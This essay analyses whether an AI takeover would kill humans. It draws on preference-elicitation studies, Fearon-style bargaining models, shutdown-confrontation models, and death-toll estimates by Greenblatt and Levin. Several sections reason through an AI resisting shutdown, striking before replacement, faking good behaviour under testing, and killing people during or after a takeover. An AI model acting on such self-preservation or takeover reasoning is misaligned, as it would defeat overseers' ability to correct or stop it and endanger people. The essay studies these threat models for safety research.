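Researchers have tried to measure what language models value by making them choose between outcomes. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as the AI receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed each of 23 models two descriptions at a time and asked which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated the questions with the options swapped, in case a model tended to answer "A" regardless of the descriptions.

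They then looked for a single scale that would explain all of a model's choices. Each outcome *x* gets an average value μ(*x*) and a spread σ(*x*), and the chance that the model prefers *x* to *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) )

Here Φ turns the gap between the two averages into a probability. The probability is 50% when the averages are equal and approaches 100% as *x*'s average rises further above the other. If a model's answers were haphazard, no set of values would fit them well.

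The values fitted the models' choices better as the models got larger. The largest models' preferences were circular (A over B, B over C and C over A) in fewer than 1% of the sets of three options that Mazeika and colleagues checked. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option they had ranked highest more than 60% of the time.

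Some of the rankings would be alarming in a ruler. Mazeika and colleagues fitted curves to the choices OpenAI's GPT-4o made about different numbers of lives, and worked out that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. If asked directly, the model might deny preferring one country's people to another's. It gave human lives positive but very unequal value, so people's safety under such a ruler might depend on their nationality.

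The fitted curves were logarithmic, and often fitted very well. With curves of that shape, a ruler's slight care for people would not shrink as the ruler grew richer. This is weak evidence, though, because the models were comparing quantities such as numbers of lives and were not being offered anything on the scale of galaxies.

Other results bear on how a ruler might come to power and whether its values would stay fixed. Mazeika and colleagues scored outcomes by how much power they would give an AI, and found that larger models tended strongly to dislike gaining power through force, though some capable models were exceptions. Larger models also disliked the idea of their preferences being reversed, more so for preferences they held more strongly. The researchers did not take this to mean that current models actively resist being changed, and retraining one model moved its political preferences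 towards those of a simulated citizens' assembly.

Newer work confirms that the rankings are orderly. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure on seven newer models, with choices about religions, animals, countries and policies. It fitted a scale to some of each model's choices and used that scale to predict the rest. The predictions were right 94.4% of the time on average, and at least 88.9% of the time for every model on every subject.

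It is unclear how much the rankings affect behaviour. The same paper reports a gap between what models prefer and what they do. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) describes an attempt to use models' preferences to improve their performance on tasks, which had no reliable effect. It also describes research in which different models professed almost identical values, far more alike than those of different people, but often behaved quite differently from what they had said. Other researchers studied the choices models actually make and found only moderate consistency.

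If GPT-4o's answers on a questionnaire do not determine how it acts, the low value it appears to place on American lives may do no harm, but its successors' apparent dislike of force may not restrain them either.

### From a supervised model to a ruler

Developers also tell models how to treat people who disagree. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to help people on their own terms, to take seriously the views of those who would object to its actions, and to be wary of flattening the world's diversity. Anthropic also forbids Claude to help anyone seize illegitimate and extreme power over society. A Claude that followed this document faithfully would be a fairly tolerant ruler, but it would refuse to take power by force.

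An AI under supervision may be considerate because it depends on people, like a politician who still needs allies. Christiano thought that rewarding AIs for kindness might make them really kind, as the need to get along with neighbours may have made humans kind. But an AI that was kind only when it had to be would pass the same tests of kindness.

Researchers can get some evidence by testing whether models' good behaviour holds up in unfamiliar situations. Carlsmith thinks it has held up fairly well so far, and he expects such tests to be useful for AIs a few steps beyond today's. But the tests would be unreliable if an AI was faking its good behaviour, and nobody can safely test what an AI would do when it first has a real chance to take over the world.

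These amounts of care are also too small for present methods to detect. If a model picks "people survive" over "people die", that shows at most that *w* is above zero. To predict what the model would do as a ruler, researchers would need to know whether *w* is above *c*, which could mean distinguishing a billionth from a trillionth. Two models that differed by that much could give the same answer to every question Mazeika and colleagues asked, even though only one of them would spare people.

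## Would an AI and its opponents fight or bargain before either had won?

An AI that has not yet won has reason not to attack people, even if it does not care about them. People can still cut off its electricity, bomb its data centres or switch it off, so a war could destroy much of what the AI wants, and the AI could lose. People have similar reasons not to attack the AI. Both sides could therefore gain from a deal that avoided fighting, even if they agreed about nothing else.

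### Why there is usually a deal to make

The standard model of this situation comes from political science. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) asks why rational leaders ever go to war, since war destroys things that both sides want and both would be better off agreeing to the same outcome without fighting. A good explanation has to show why they did not reach a deal that both preferred to war. Such a deal can exist even when the two sides want different things, one of them expects to gain more than it loses by fighting, and no world police force exists to stop them, so these facts alone do not explain the war.

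Suppose an AI and humanity dispute resources worth 1 in total. If they fight, the AI wins with probability *p*, and humanity wins otherwise. The war destroys a share *d* of the resources, and the winner takes the rest. The AI's expected gain from fighting is *p*(1 − *d*), and humanity's is (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*).

The AI will accept any deal that gives it at least *p*(1 − *d*). Humanity wants to keep at least (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), so the most it will let the AI have is 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). The shares between these two limits make up the bargaining range, and the width of the range is

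[1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)] − *p*(1 − *d*) = *d*

If each side is equally likely to win and a war would destroy a fifth of all resources, each can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the original total from fighting. Both the AI and humanity will therefore accept any split that gives each of them at least 0.4. An equal split would give each 0.5.

The range stays just as wide when one side is much stronger. If the AI had a 90% chance of winning, the range would run from 0.72 to 0.92, which is much worse for people. It would narrow only if the war would destroy less.

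Each side in this model values only its own share, so the model already covers an AI and people who are indifferent to each other. It still predicts that they will have a deal to make.

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, relied on this point in a dispute with Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital money. The dispute began in April 2024, when Leong (2024) shared a paper by the philosopher Leonard Dung in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*. Dung argued that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, partly because doing so would serve many different aims an AI might have. Barnett replied that large countries also have aims that others do not share, yet they do not usually try to conquer the world. He thought this was mainly because war is expensive and risky. Dung answered that a single agent with enough power and no concern for people would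 probably still try to take control.

Barnett also asked people to imagine genetically engineered humans, or human minds running on computers, who became far more powerful than everyone else. Most expected these beings to trade and compromise with ordinary humans, and tended to explain this by saying that the beings would share human values. Barnett objected that in economic models, peace results from the losses war would cause, and that an AI would face those losses too.

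Wei Dai thought that empathy must also help to keep the peace. Barnett pointed out that people presumably had empathy in 1500, when war was more common. He suggested that war has become less common because people now have more to lose, trade more with other countries and are older on average, though he had little confidence in any of these explanations. Wei Dai replied that without empathy there would have been even more wars, both then and now. Both claims could be true, because empathy could prevent some wars in every century without explaining why some centuries are more peaceful than others.

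### Values that leave no room for a deal

Fearon's argument does not cover states that enjoy fighting, and some other values also make a deal harder to reach. Suppose the AI is spiteful, and dislikes people having a resource as much as it likes having it. In an even war, it expects both itself and people to gain 0.4, so the war is worth zero to it. It will now refuse any deal that gives it less than half.

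People who care only about their own share will let the AI have up to 0.6 of the resources, so they can make a deal even with this AI, which insists on at least half. If people hate the AI as much as it hates them, they will also insist on half, and the only possible deal is an equal split. If both sides hate each other any more than that, no deal is possible, because each would rather lose some of its own resources than let the other keep so much.

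An AI could also have a goal for which a partial share is useless. Suppose its project needs 70% of all resources. In the example with even odds, people will let it have at most 60%, which is worth nothing to it. A war gives it a 50% chance of getting 80%, so it fights. An AI with an insatiable goal is easier to bargain with in this respect. If it wants as many paperclips as possible, it can make half as many with half the resources, so it gains from every addition to its share.

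Sometimes neither side will agree to divide what is in dispute. In *Causes of War*, Baliga and Sjöström (2024) mention disputes over sacred places, where each side may accept only complete victory, and note that pride or ideology can also rule out compromise. A fanatical AI that wanted everyone to share its beliefs might likewise refuse to compromise.

Fearon thinks that few disputes between states are indivisible. Most involve several issues, so one side can concede one in return for something else. The two sides could also, in principle, take turns or draw lots. The AI that needs 70% could toss a coin with people for the larger share, which would give it the same chance of success as a war without destroying anything. But the loser could then refuse to hand anything over and fight. Powell (2006) therefore treats indivisible stakes as a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides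 would prefer to war fails because one of them cannot be trusted to keep it.

### Disagreeing about who would win

Wei Dai looked into the research on war and got the impression that economists were still confused about it. The simplest model predicts that rational opponents will settle, but wars happen, and there is no agreement on which more complicated model best explains them. In his example, a war with an AI might start if the AI thinks it has a 99% chance of winning and people think they have a 50% chance.

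If a war would destroy a fifth of the resources, the AI demands at least 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.792. People demand at least 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. These demands add up to 1.192, which exceeds the total of 1, so no division can satisfy both.

A little overconfidence does not prevent a deal. When a war would destroy a fifth of everything, the two sides can still agree if their estimates of their own chances add up to no more than 1.25. In Wei Dai's example, the estimates add up to 1.49, so the war would have to destroy about a third of everything for a deal to be possible.

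Barnett agreed that human irrationality could plausibly cause a war with AIs, and suggested a chance of more than 10%, but he did not think war was the default. He argued that people are already irrational, yet most of them are not living in a war zone at any given time. He did not see why replacing one irrational side with a more rational one would make war more likely. Wei Dai answered that people have plenty of evidence about wars between humans, which helps them judge their chances, but none about wars with AIs.

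This exchange partly inspired Goldstein's paper on war between AIs and humans, which gives more reasons to expect disagreement. An AI's score on a multiple-choice test can't be converted into a chance of winning a war. Germs and poison gas don't harm software. The AI might make decisions in nanoseconds, and nobody could read its plans by looking inside it. Some people may refuse to believe an AI could be a serious opponent. If they are certain of winning, they will demand 0.8 in the example, and any AI that gives itself more than a 25% chance of winning will fight rather than accept the rest.

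*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* describes a similar difficulty between rival countries. Satellite images can show how big an adversary's data centres are, but it is much harder to tell from a distance which algorithms they run. A war over AI could also start before any AI was able to fight one, because a country might attack to stop a rival from building a very powerful AI.

Disagreement about who would win does not fully explain a war, because each side could learn from the other's confidence. Fearon cites a result by the economist Robert Aumann, which implies that rational agents who start from the same assumptions cannot go on openly disagreeing about the odds. If an AI is sure it will win, people should consider that it may know something they don't.

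But people know the AI might be bluffing. Even an honest AI might be unable to prove its strength without losing it. For example, if it had found a way into an army's computers, showing the army how it got in would let the army keep it out. Something similar may have happened before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–5. Many Russians had a low opinion of Japan's military, and the historian Ian Nish, whom Fearon quotes, suggests this may have been because the Japanese army concealed its strength.

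Secrets about strength are more dangerous than secrets about how much each side dreads a war. If the odds are known, a mediator can offer each side a share equal to its chance of winning. At even odds, each gets half, which is better than an even chance of winning whatever the war leaves, however little either side minds fighting. Baliga and Sjöström explain that no such procedure can guarantee peace when each side's strength is secret. A strong side will settle only for a large share, so a weak side has a reason to pretend to be strong. The only way to discourage this is to make claims of strength carry some risk of war.

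An AI with entirely selfish aims could therefore still be fairly safe to bargain with if both sides knew how strong it was. People who knew much more about its aims but could not judge its strength might end up fighting it.

### Striking before the balance shifts

Wei Dai thought a lack of trust was a more likely cause of war. People who agreed to peace now could not easily know whether the AI would take everything once it was stronger, and they might suspect a trick in any guarantee it offered. He expected that people who accepted peace without a credible guarantee would soon lose what they had, all at once or gradually, through scams, persuasion, blackmail and theft.

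A side that expects to become weaker may attack while it still has a good chance of winning. This is called preventive war. Goldstein's examples include Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to stop Iraq from developing nuclear weapons.

Suppose humanity would have a 60% chance of winning a war against an AI today, but only a 10% chance later. Controlling all the resources is worth 1 in the present and 9 in the future, because the future is much longer. A war would permanently destroy a fifth of the resources, and its winner would keep the rest for good. If people fight now, they can expect

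0.6 × 0.8 × (1 + 9) = 4.8

If they keep the peace, the most the AI can give them today is everything, which is worth 1. But later, the AI will be able to expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 from a war, so it will leave them at most 0.28. The best that peace can offer them is therefore

1 + 9 × 0.28 = 3.52

People do better by attacking, even if the AI hands over everything it has today.

The war is still wasteful. The AI can expect only 0.4 × 0.8 × 10 = 3.2 from it. If people kept 55% of the resources forever, they would get 5.5 and the AI would get 4.5, so both would be better off. But the AI cannot credibly promise to leave people with 55% when it could later take much more. Fearon stresses that this inability to commit causes the war, not the growth in power itself.

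Goldstein expects such large shifts because developers keep training AIs with more data and computing power, and because AIs may help to improve other AIs. New abilities can also appear suddenly, which is especially dangerous because it leaves less time to adjust the deal in small steps. With a smaller shift, in which humanity's chances in the example fell to 30% instead of 10%, peace could be worth up to 1 + 9 × 0.44 = 4.96 to people, and the AI could persuade them not to attack.

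The AI might also be the side that expects to get weaker. Developers regularly replace their models with newer ones, and an AI whose successor will have different aims may never have a better chance of winning than it has now. It might attack early, even with poor odds, unless its developers could promise that, after retiring it, they would give it something it wants.

Some deals fail because the deal itself would change the balance of power. People might demand an off switch, which would weaken the AI, or the AI might demand the right to improve itself, which would make it stronger. Goldstein thinks it would be unusually hard to compromise on either demand.

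Paying an opponent to stay peaceful can have the same effect. Baliga and Sjöström call this Ethelred's trap, after the English king who tried to buy off Danish invaders. An AI that received a new data centre in return for keeping the peace could use it to become more dangerous. But a series of small deals may still avoid war if power grows smoothly with wealth and the stronger side can keep short-term promises.

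Fixed values could help with these problems. If an AI's final aims included keeping its promises, and those aims could never change, it would still keep a deal after becoming powerful enough to break it. An AI that gave enough weight to what people wanted would leave them a decent share even without a promise. But people would have to know that the AI had these values, and an AI that planned to break the deal would have strong reason to pretend it had them.

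The danger grows if striking first is an advantage. Suppose either side would have a 70% chance of winning if it struck first, and a war would destroy a fifth of everything. Each side can expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 of the total from a surprise attack. These shares add up to 1.12, which is more than there is to divide, so neither side can be sure the other will be content with any division. Baliga and Sjöström call a war that starts for this reason "preemptive", because the attacker fears an immediate attack rather than a slow change in the balance of power.

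Such a war could start even if both sides preferred peace. If there is a small chance that the AI is determined to attack whatever happens, the most nervous people may want to strike first to be safe. A peaceful AI that knows this has more reason to strike first, which gives calmer people more reason to attack, and so on. A hotline might help, but neither side could be sure that the other was telling the truth.

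### The threat of being switched off

An AI that has nothing against anyone's values could still attack people because they can switch it off. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, calculates when attacking would benefit the AI. In the model, the AI gets a reward of 1 at each step while it is running, and people shut it down with probability *p* at each step. The AI has a discount factor γ, which means it values a reward at the next step at γ times the same reward now.

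If it cooperates for as long as people let it run, its expected total is

1 + γ(1 − *p*) + γ²(1 − *p*)² + … = 1 / (1 − γ(1 − *p*))

It can also confront people, which means disabling their ability to shut it down, by force if necessary. This costs it *C* as well as the first step's reward, but afterwards it runs forever. Its total is then

γ + γ² + γ³ + … − *C* = γ / (1 − γ) − *C*

With a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown per step, cooperation is worth about 50.25 steps of reward and confrontation is worth 99 − *C*. The AI therefore does better by confronting people if *C* is less than about 48.75. A less patient AI, with a discount factor of 0.9 and a 10% chance of shutdown per step, would do better by confronting people only if *C* were less than about 3.74. With a discount factor of 0.5 and a 50% chance of shutdown per step, an AI would not confront people even if it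 lost only the first step's reward by doing so.

These numbers mean different things depending on how long a step is. If a step is a year, the first AI is very patient and unlikely to be shut down soon, and it would give up almost half a century of reward to be safe. If a step is a day, the same AI is short-sighted and in serious danger. It values a reward a year from now at about 2.5% of the same reward today, people have about a 97% chance of shutting it down within the year, and it would give up about seven weeks of reward to be safe.

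Saklakov then argues that if the AI would lose nothing by confronting people, and both sides know this, there is no peaceful equilibrium, meaning no peaceful situation in which neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour. People expect the AI to attack, so they try to shut it down first. The AI expects that, so it has no reason to cooperate. Peace is stable only if confrontation would leave the AI worse off, for example because it is strongly averse to harming people.

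This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that confrontation always succeeds. Suppose it succeeds with probability *s*, and that people shut the AI down for good if it fails. Confrontation is then worth 99*s* − *C*. Even if *C* is zero, confrontation is worth trying only if its chance of success is above about 51%. If *C* is 10, the threshold is about 61%. Saklakov's patient AI would therefore cooperate if it thought it would probably lose.

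The model also leaves out deals. It treats the chance of shutdown as fixed, but people could offer to lower it. If they cut it from 1% to 0.1% per step, cooperation would be worth about 91 to the AI, and it would give up only about 8 steps of reward to be safe from shutdown. If confrontation could also fail, then at that lower risk the AI would need a success rate of about 92% to consider it, even with *C* at zero. If people never shut the AI down, cooperation would be worth 100, more than it could get from confrontation.

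People can offer this only if the AI is safe enough to leave running, and each side would have to trust the other. The AI might suspect that people would break their promise once they had a better model, and people might worry that an AI under lighter supervision would prepare an attack. So the two could still end up in conflict. But the theorem does not show that they must, because it includes only two options for people, trusting the AI or trying to shut it down.

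Saklakov's AI also gains nothing by waiting, since it is already certain to win and would lose no less by acting later. He acknowledges in a footnote that the analysis would be more complicated if waiting could make success more likely or reduce the AI's losses. An AI that was quickly becoming more powerful might do better to behave well for another year if it expected to survive that long.

### Keeping a war limited

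Even enemies at war may want to avoid some kinds of fighting. Goldstein represents this as a game in which each side chooses between limited and total war. If both choose limited war, each gets 0.4. If both choose total war, each gets 0.1. If only one chooses total war, it gets 0.3 and the other gets nothing. Each side therefore does best by doing whatever it expects the other to do. With these numbers, a side will choose limited war only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do the same.

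The economist Thomas Schelling argued that people often solve such problems by using focal points, options that stand out to everyone. If several people have to name the same positive number without talking, most choose 1. Armies similarly treat a coastline, a national border or the use of nuclear weapons as an obvious limit, even without a formal agreement.

Many of these limits depend on both sides having similar things to lose. One army spares the other's cities partly because it wants its own cities spared. An AI might have no cities, and no civilians distinct from its soldiers, so people would have nothing to spare in return. Its computers might be inside human cities, where people could not bomb them without killing other people.

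This argument is stronger on how bad a war would be than on whether one would start. In Fearon's model, a more destructive war widens the bargaining range, so the prospect of total war gives both sides more reason to settle. It might still make war more likely if they began with a clash they meant to keep small but could not.

### What could make peace more likely

Goldstein's remedies follow from the causes he describes:

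- **Better information.** Developers could test AIs for abilities that would matter in a war, study what happens inside them, and run war games. They could also build AIs that analyse evidence in ways similar to humans.
- **Slower shifts in power.** Governments could cap increases in AI capabilities and limit the use of AIs to improve other AIs.
- **More focal points.** People could keep civilian and military AIs separate or give AIs a territory of their own, such as Antarctica. They could also publish a list that matched each human city with a computing cluster, which they would destroy if an AI attacked that city.
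- **More to lose from fighting.** AIs could own property and make contracts, so that both sides gained from trade. They could also become citizens of democracies or have a democratic state of their own, since democracies almost never go to war with one another.
- **Less unity among AIs.** Developers could build AIs with many different designs, which might make it harder for them to act together, and encourage them to identify with existing countries.

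In the bargaining model, trade widens the bargaining range. Suppose peaceful trade would add 0.1 to the total, while a war would still leave only 0.8. The two sides would then have 1.1 to divide if they kept the peace, and the range would grow from 0.2 to 0.3. But trade also gives the AI money and allies, and a territory would give it somewhere to build up its strength. People who made these concessions while the AI was improving quickly could end up in Ethelred's trap.

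Capping capabilities deals more directly with the danger of preventive war. If humanity's chance of winning stayed at 60%, people would have no reason to attack before it fell. But the cap would have to last, and an AI that wanted more power would have a reason to evade it. People would also have to enforce the cap on one another, because a country that secretly broke it might gain an advantage over other countries as well as over the AIs.

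Barnett, and later some readers of Goldstein's work, doubted that a war would divide cleanly into humans against AIs. Goldstein replied that his argument needs only one AI, or a group of AIs acting together, with enough power to compete with human states. Divisions among humans could still make a deal harder. One government might negotiate with an AI while a rival armed it, and a leader who expected only other people to die might start a war that was bad for the country as a whole. Fearon's model leaves out such leaders because it treats each state as a single decision-maker.

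Another reader imagined a disaster more like a hurricane than a hostile person, and said that nobody can negotiate with a hurricane. The objection is fair if the AI cannot understand an offer or change its plans in response. But an AI capable enough to take over the world could probably do both. Whether it would want to bargain depends on its aims and on how much harm people could still do to it.

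Goldstein limits his analysis to AIs of roughly human power, which he considers a wide range. One reader doubted that it is wide. If AIs pass through that range quickly, an AI would have little reason to start a war before leaving it. It could accept almost any terms and wait until nobody could enforce them. People would have a stronger motive to attack first, but only if they realised in time how powerful the AI was about to become.

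## How violent would a takeover have to be?

An obviously unbeatable AI might take power with hardly any fighting, because people who are sure to lose have little reason to resist. One only slightly stronger than its opponents might have to fight a long war. AIs might also end up in charge without force, either by lawfully acquiring wealth and office or because economies and governments gradually stopped needing people.

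### Why a weaker AI might kill more people

*A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* says that classic accounts of AI risk rely heavily on the assumption that an AI could take over the world very easily and in many different ways. Such an AI might break into computer systems, blackmail officials or release a deadly virus. If all of these methods were almost certain to work, even a faint preference could determine which one it chose.

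Suppose an AI has a 99.9999% chance of taking over the world quietly, and a 99.99999% chance if it kills most people first. Killing them would improve its odds by less than one in a million, so it would take over quietly if it valued their lives at even a millionth of what it would gain by ruling. A weaker AI might have a 60% chance of winning quietly and an 80% chance if it killed most people. To spare them, it would have to value their lives at more than a fifth of what it would gain by ruling, about two hundred thousand times the threshold for the stronger AI. An AI that did not care about their lives at all would kill them in both cases.

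Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's notes on deaths from AI takeover, expects weaker AIs to kill a larger share of people for this reason. He adds that an AI with only partial control might later kill people because they were still a slight threat, and that earlier failed attempts could also kill many. Christiano thinks a weak AI might threaten people to make them back down and then carry out its threats.

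Something similar may happen in civil wars. Wood (2010), in *Rebel capability and strategic violence against civilians*, argues that weak rebel groups have more reason to attack civilians because they cannot offer enough to win people's loyalty. Stronger rebels can reward their supporters and be more selective about whom they punish. But Wood (2014) points out in *Opportunities to kill or incentives for restraint?* that strength also makes killing easier. *Military capacity and state-perpetrated killings during internal conflicts* uses data on 60 governments and 195 rebel groups to argue that a stronger army makes a government kill more civilians when it would face few political consequences for doing so. An AI that had already won would face almost none, so its strength would protect people only if the AI had some other reason not to kill them.

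During a takeover, an AI could have reason to spare people because it needs them. Greenblatt thinks an AI might kill fewer people to keep human allies for a while. Until robots can run power stations and chip factories, an AI that killed the workers would soon run short of electricity and spare parts.

This protects people only while they are useful, and mainly those on the AI's side. When Hernán Cortés conquered the Aztec capital in 1521, most of his army consisted of Indigenous allies, many of them from the state of Tlaxcala. Tlaxcala kept special privileges under Spanish rule, but epidemics killed most of its people within about a century.

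### Taking power without force

Barnett thinks the term "AI takeover" is ambiguous. It makes people imagine a violent revolution, but AIs might instead gain legal rights and get hired to run society. He thinks it would be bad for AIs to take power by force, but probably good, or at least morally neutral, for people to hand over power willingly.

He also thinks AIs would usually prefer the lawful route. An AI could take a job and buy what it wanted with its wages. A coup might fail, and every ally the AI recruited would make discovery more likely. AIs would have reason to respect people's property even once people were too weak to defend it, because newer models would eventually overtake each of them, and a norm against robbing the obsolete would then protect them too.

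This last reason does not apply to a world-governing AI. Barnett has in mind many AIs living under shared laws. If one of them lawfully gained enough power to stop anyone from building its successor, it would never have to fear becoming obsolete, and nobody could enforce the law against it.

AIs could also kill people without breaking any laws. A commenter asked Barnett to imagine AIs buying up farmland for other uses until many people could not feed themselves. Barnett agreed that this would be bad, but expected automation to create so much wealth that investments, welfare, charity and jobs that customers prefer humans to do would easily support everyone. He is probably right that AIs could afford to feed people, but they might not choose to.

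*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of the world even if no AI tried to take it. Economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. Pay for work makes up about 60% of America's GDP, and consumer spending about 70%. A government funded by taxes on workers needs them to be healthy, educated and reasonably content. If it were funded by taxes on AI companies instead, it would have little incentive to give citizens a say. People might try to use politics to protect their jobs, but companies that profited from replacing them could use those profits to influence politicians and public opinion.

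Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a more extreme outcome. In "relative disempowerment", people may be richer than ever but no longer decide much. In "absolute disempowerment", AIs outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities. This could end in human extinction without any violence.

It is hard to believe that billions of people would starve so quietly. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, describes one in which people hand over their decisions to AIs and never challenge them. If people did rebel, the timing would matter a lot. Today a government that wants to crush a rebellion needs soldiers who are willing to shoot. Once machines had replaced those soldiers, a rebellion might be more violent and less likely to succeed.

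The decline of Europe's landed aristocrats is a partial precedent. They owned most of the capital when the Industrial Revolution began, but still lost their dominance. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) notes that this happened violently in some countries and peacefully in many others. But a duke who lost his influence could still sell his land or join a bank, whereas people who lost theirs to AIs might have nothing to sell. Unlike the people who replaced the aristocrats, the AIs would also not need food or air.

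Gradual disempowerment also might not produce a single ruler. It could leave many AIs, companies and governments competing with one another, and one AI would govern the world only if it later defeated or absorbed the rest.

### War between AIs

Christiano thinks that if humanity dies after a takeover, the most likely reason is conflict among powerful AIs, because an AI at war cannot accept delays that would hardly matter to a sole ruler.

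Suppose two AIs are fighting for the world with equal chances of winning. One of them could avoid wrecking the land people live on, but the delay would cut its chance to 45%. It would give up 5% of everything on average, so it would protect people only if its weight on sparing them, w, were above 0.05. If the same delay used only a billionth of a sole ruler's resources, a weight fifty million times smaller would be enough. An AI that cared about people might even sacrifice some of them to win, because it feared what its rival would do to the rest.

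Soares does not particularly expect drawn-out fights over resources. He thinks one AI could gain a decisive advantage more easily than Christiano expects, which would keep such conflicts short. So the danger depends partly on how closely matched the leading AIs are. It also depends on how many AIs there are. Greenblatt points out that having many rogue AIs makes it more likely that at least one would benefit from mass death, for instance from a pandemic.

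A fight between AIs would be a real war, but it might have nothing to do with what people believed. Two AIs that both liked people could still fight over which of them would rule, and people would be caught in the fighting.

### Greenblatt's estimate

In 2025, Greenblatt guessed that if misaligned AIs took over, about 50% of people now alive would die in expectation, and that extinction would be about 25% likely. The 50% figure is an average across all the ways a takeover might go, not a prediction that half of humanity would die. He defined extinction as the takeover leading to the death of every human within 300 years.

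Both figures are conditional on a takeover happening. Greenblatt also doesn't count it as a takeover if AIs gain power by trading with humans and mostly keep their side of the deal, so his estimate does not cover the peaceful route that Barnett hopes for.

He divided the deaths among three causes:

| Cause | Chance that a large share of people die | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 25% | 15% |
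| Hostile motives | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover itself | No figure, but about 25% of people die in expectation | 5% |

The middle column includes cases of extinction. The figures for the takeover itself assume that industrial growth does not kill everyone.

The figures for industrial growth depend on whether the AI has a reason to spare people. Greenblatt thought there was about an 85% chance that it would have at least a slight reason, either because it cared about people or because someone else rewarded it for sparing them. He guessed that a slight reason would fail to protect people about 20% of the time, for example because the AI was impatient or in a race. The chance that the AI has such a reason and that it protects people is therefore 0.85 × 0.8, or about 70%.

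He also saw perhaps a 30% chance that the AI would care strongly, meaning by more than one part in a thousand. Strong care would probably overcome most of the problems that defeat slight care, so he lowered the failure rate from 20% to 15%. Some AIs might also not want to expand quickly. After these adjustments, he expected industrial growth to kill about 30% of people on average.

The three chances of extinction add up to slightly less than 25%. In the other 75% of cases, Greenblatt expected about 35% of people to die, which adds roughly 25% and brings the overall expected share of people killed to about 50%.

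These are guesses by one person, Greenblatt, who called his notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. The result depends heavily on his 85% estimate for slight care, which one commenter would not put above 10–15%. If it were 12%, the chance that slight care both existed and worked would fall from about 70% to about 10%. Industrial growth would then kill most people in roughly nine cases out of ten, unless the AI was not interested in growth.

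### Levin's two peaks

Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, likes some of Greenblatt's approach but expects a takeover to kill far more people. He also thinks the likely outcomes are at two extremes, with either relatively few deaths or the death of nearly everyone. His overall forecast is:

- a 29% chance of extinction, or of a tiny remnant living in something like a zoo;
- an 8% chance that superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of people;
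- a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%.

These three figures cover futures both with and without a takeover. If there is a takeover, Levin expects about 89% of people to die, which is the figure comparable to Greenblatt's 50%. Levin does not show how he got 89%, but it would follow if the whole 63% consists of futures without a takeover and the middle cases kill half of humanity on average. The expected share of deaths in the remaining 37% would then be (29 + 4) / 37, or about 89%, and the chance of extinction or a tiny remnant after a takeover would be 29 / 37, or about 78%. On this reading, there is almost no chance that a takeover would kill hardly anyone.

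Levin and Greenblatt differ partly because Levin expects people to fight back. He argues that if the oceans were about to boil, people would resist desperately and would either defeat the AI in time or give it a reason to exterminate them. Greenblatt assumes that the AI has effectively all power by this stage. Levin's argument is therefore stronger for an AI that is still fighting than for an established ruler, which could stop a rebellion without killing everyone.

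Levin also doubts that an AI would care just enough to take power without killing people, but too little to stop billions from dying as a side effect. This is a good point if protecting everyone takes little more effort than protecting a few. But an AI might keep a few thousand people in a shelter and let the rest die, an outcome Levin groups with extinction.

He then argues that defences tend to hold until they suddenly collapse. Hospitals keep deaths low in a pandemic until they are overwhelmed, and an army can protect civilians from massacre until it loses. He adds that few disasters stop halfway. Most airliner accidents kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

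Unlike passengers in a plane crash, people are spread across the world, so some might adapt and survive even a terrible disaster caused by an AI. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) therefore argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that extinction needs a separate explanation. Past disasters have often killed only part of a population. The Black Death reduced the populations it reached by tens of percent, according to *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?*. But an AI trying to exterminate people could search for survivors, which a plague cannot do, so it would make sense for the death toll to be close to either zero or everyone. If people were dying as a side effect of the AI's wars or industry, there is less reason to think the toll would be near one of those extremes.

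Finally, Levin thinks a rogue AI might not be rational. In his view, models that defy people today are usually hallucinating or slipping into a malicious persona, so a future AI might kill everyone even if that badly hurt its own interests. Greenblatt, by contrast, imagines an AI that weighs a month's delay against the resources of distant galaxies. Carlsmith, as before, draws a less pessimistic conclusion from the same kind of evidence. An AI as unstable as Levin fears might also find it harder to take over the world and stay in charge.

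### Coups, conquests and jellyfish

Many sudden seizures of power kill nobody. In *Will there be blood?*, De Bruin (2019) studied 377 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017 and found that just under half involved deaths. Coups led by senior officers were less bloody than those led by junior officers and enlisted men. Coups against military rulers were also less bloody than those against civilian dictators. De Bruin's explanation is that military rulers can better judge whether a coup will succeed, and have less reason to cling to power because they tend to fare better after losing it.

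If an AI takeover worked like a coup, it would be less violent when everyone could see who would win and the losers expected decent treatment. But a coup usually changes who runs a state and leaves most of the state as it was. The new rulers still need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, while an AI might eventually need none of them. Counts of deaths during a coup also leave out whatever the new rulers do later.

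Conquests can be far deadlier. In the first hundred years of European colonisation, the population of the Americas may have fallen by as much as 90%. In Mexico, smallpox killed an estimated 5 to 8 million of about 25 million people within six months, according to *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention*. The disease also killed Indigenous leaders, which made the Spanish conquest quicker.

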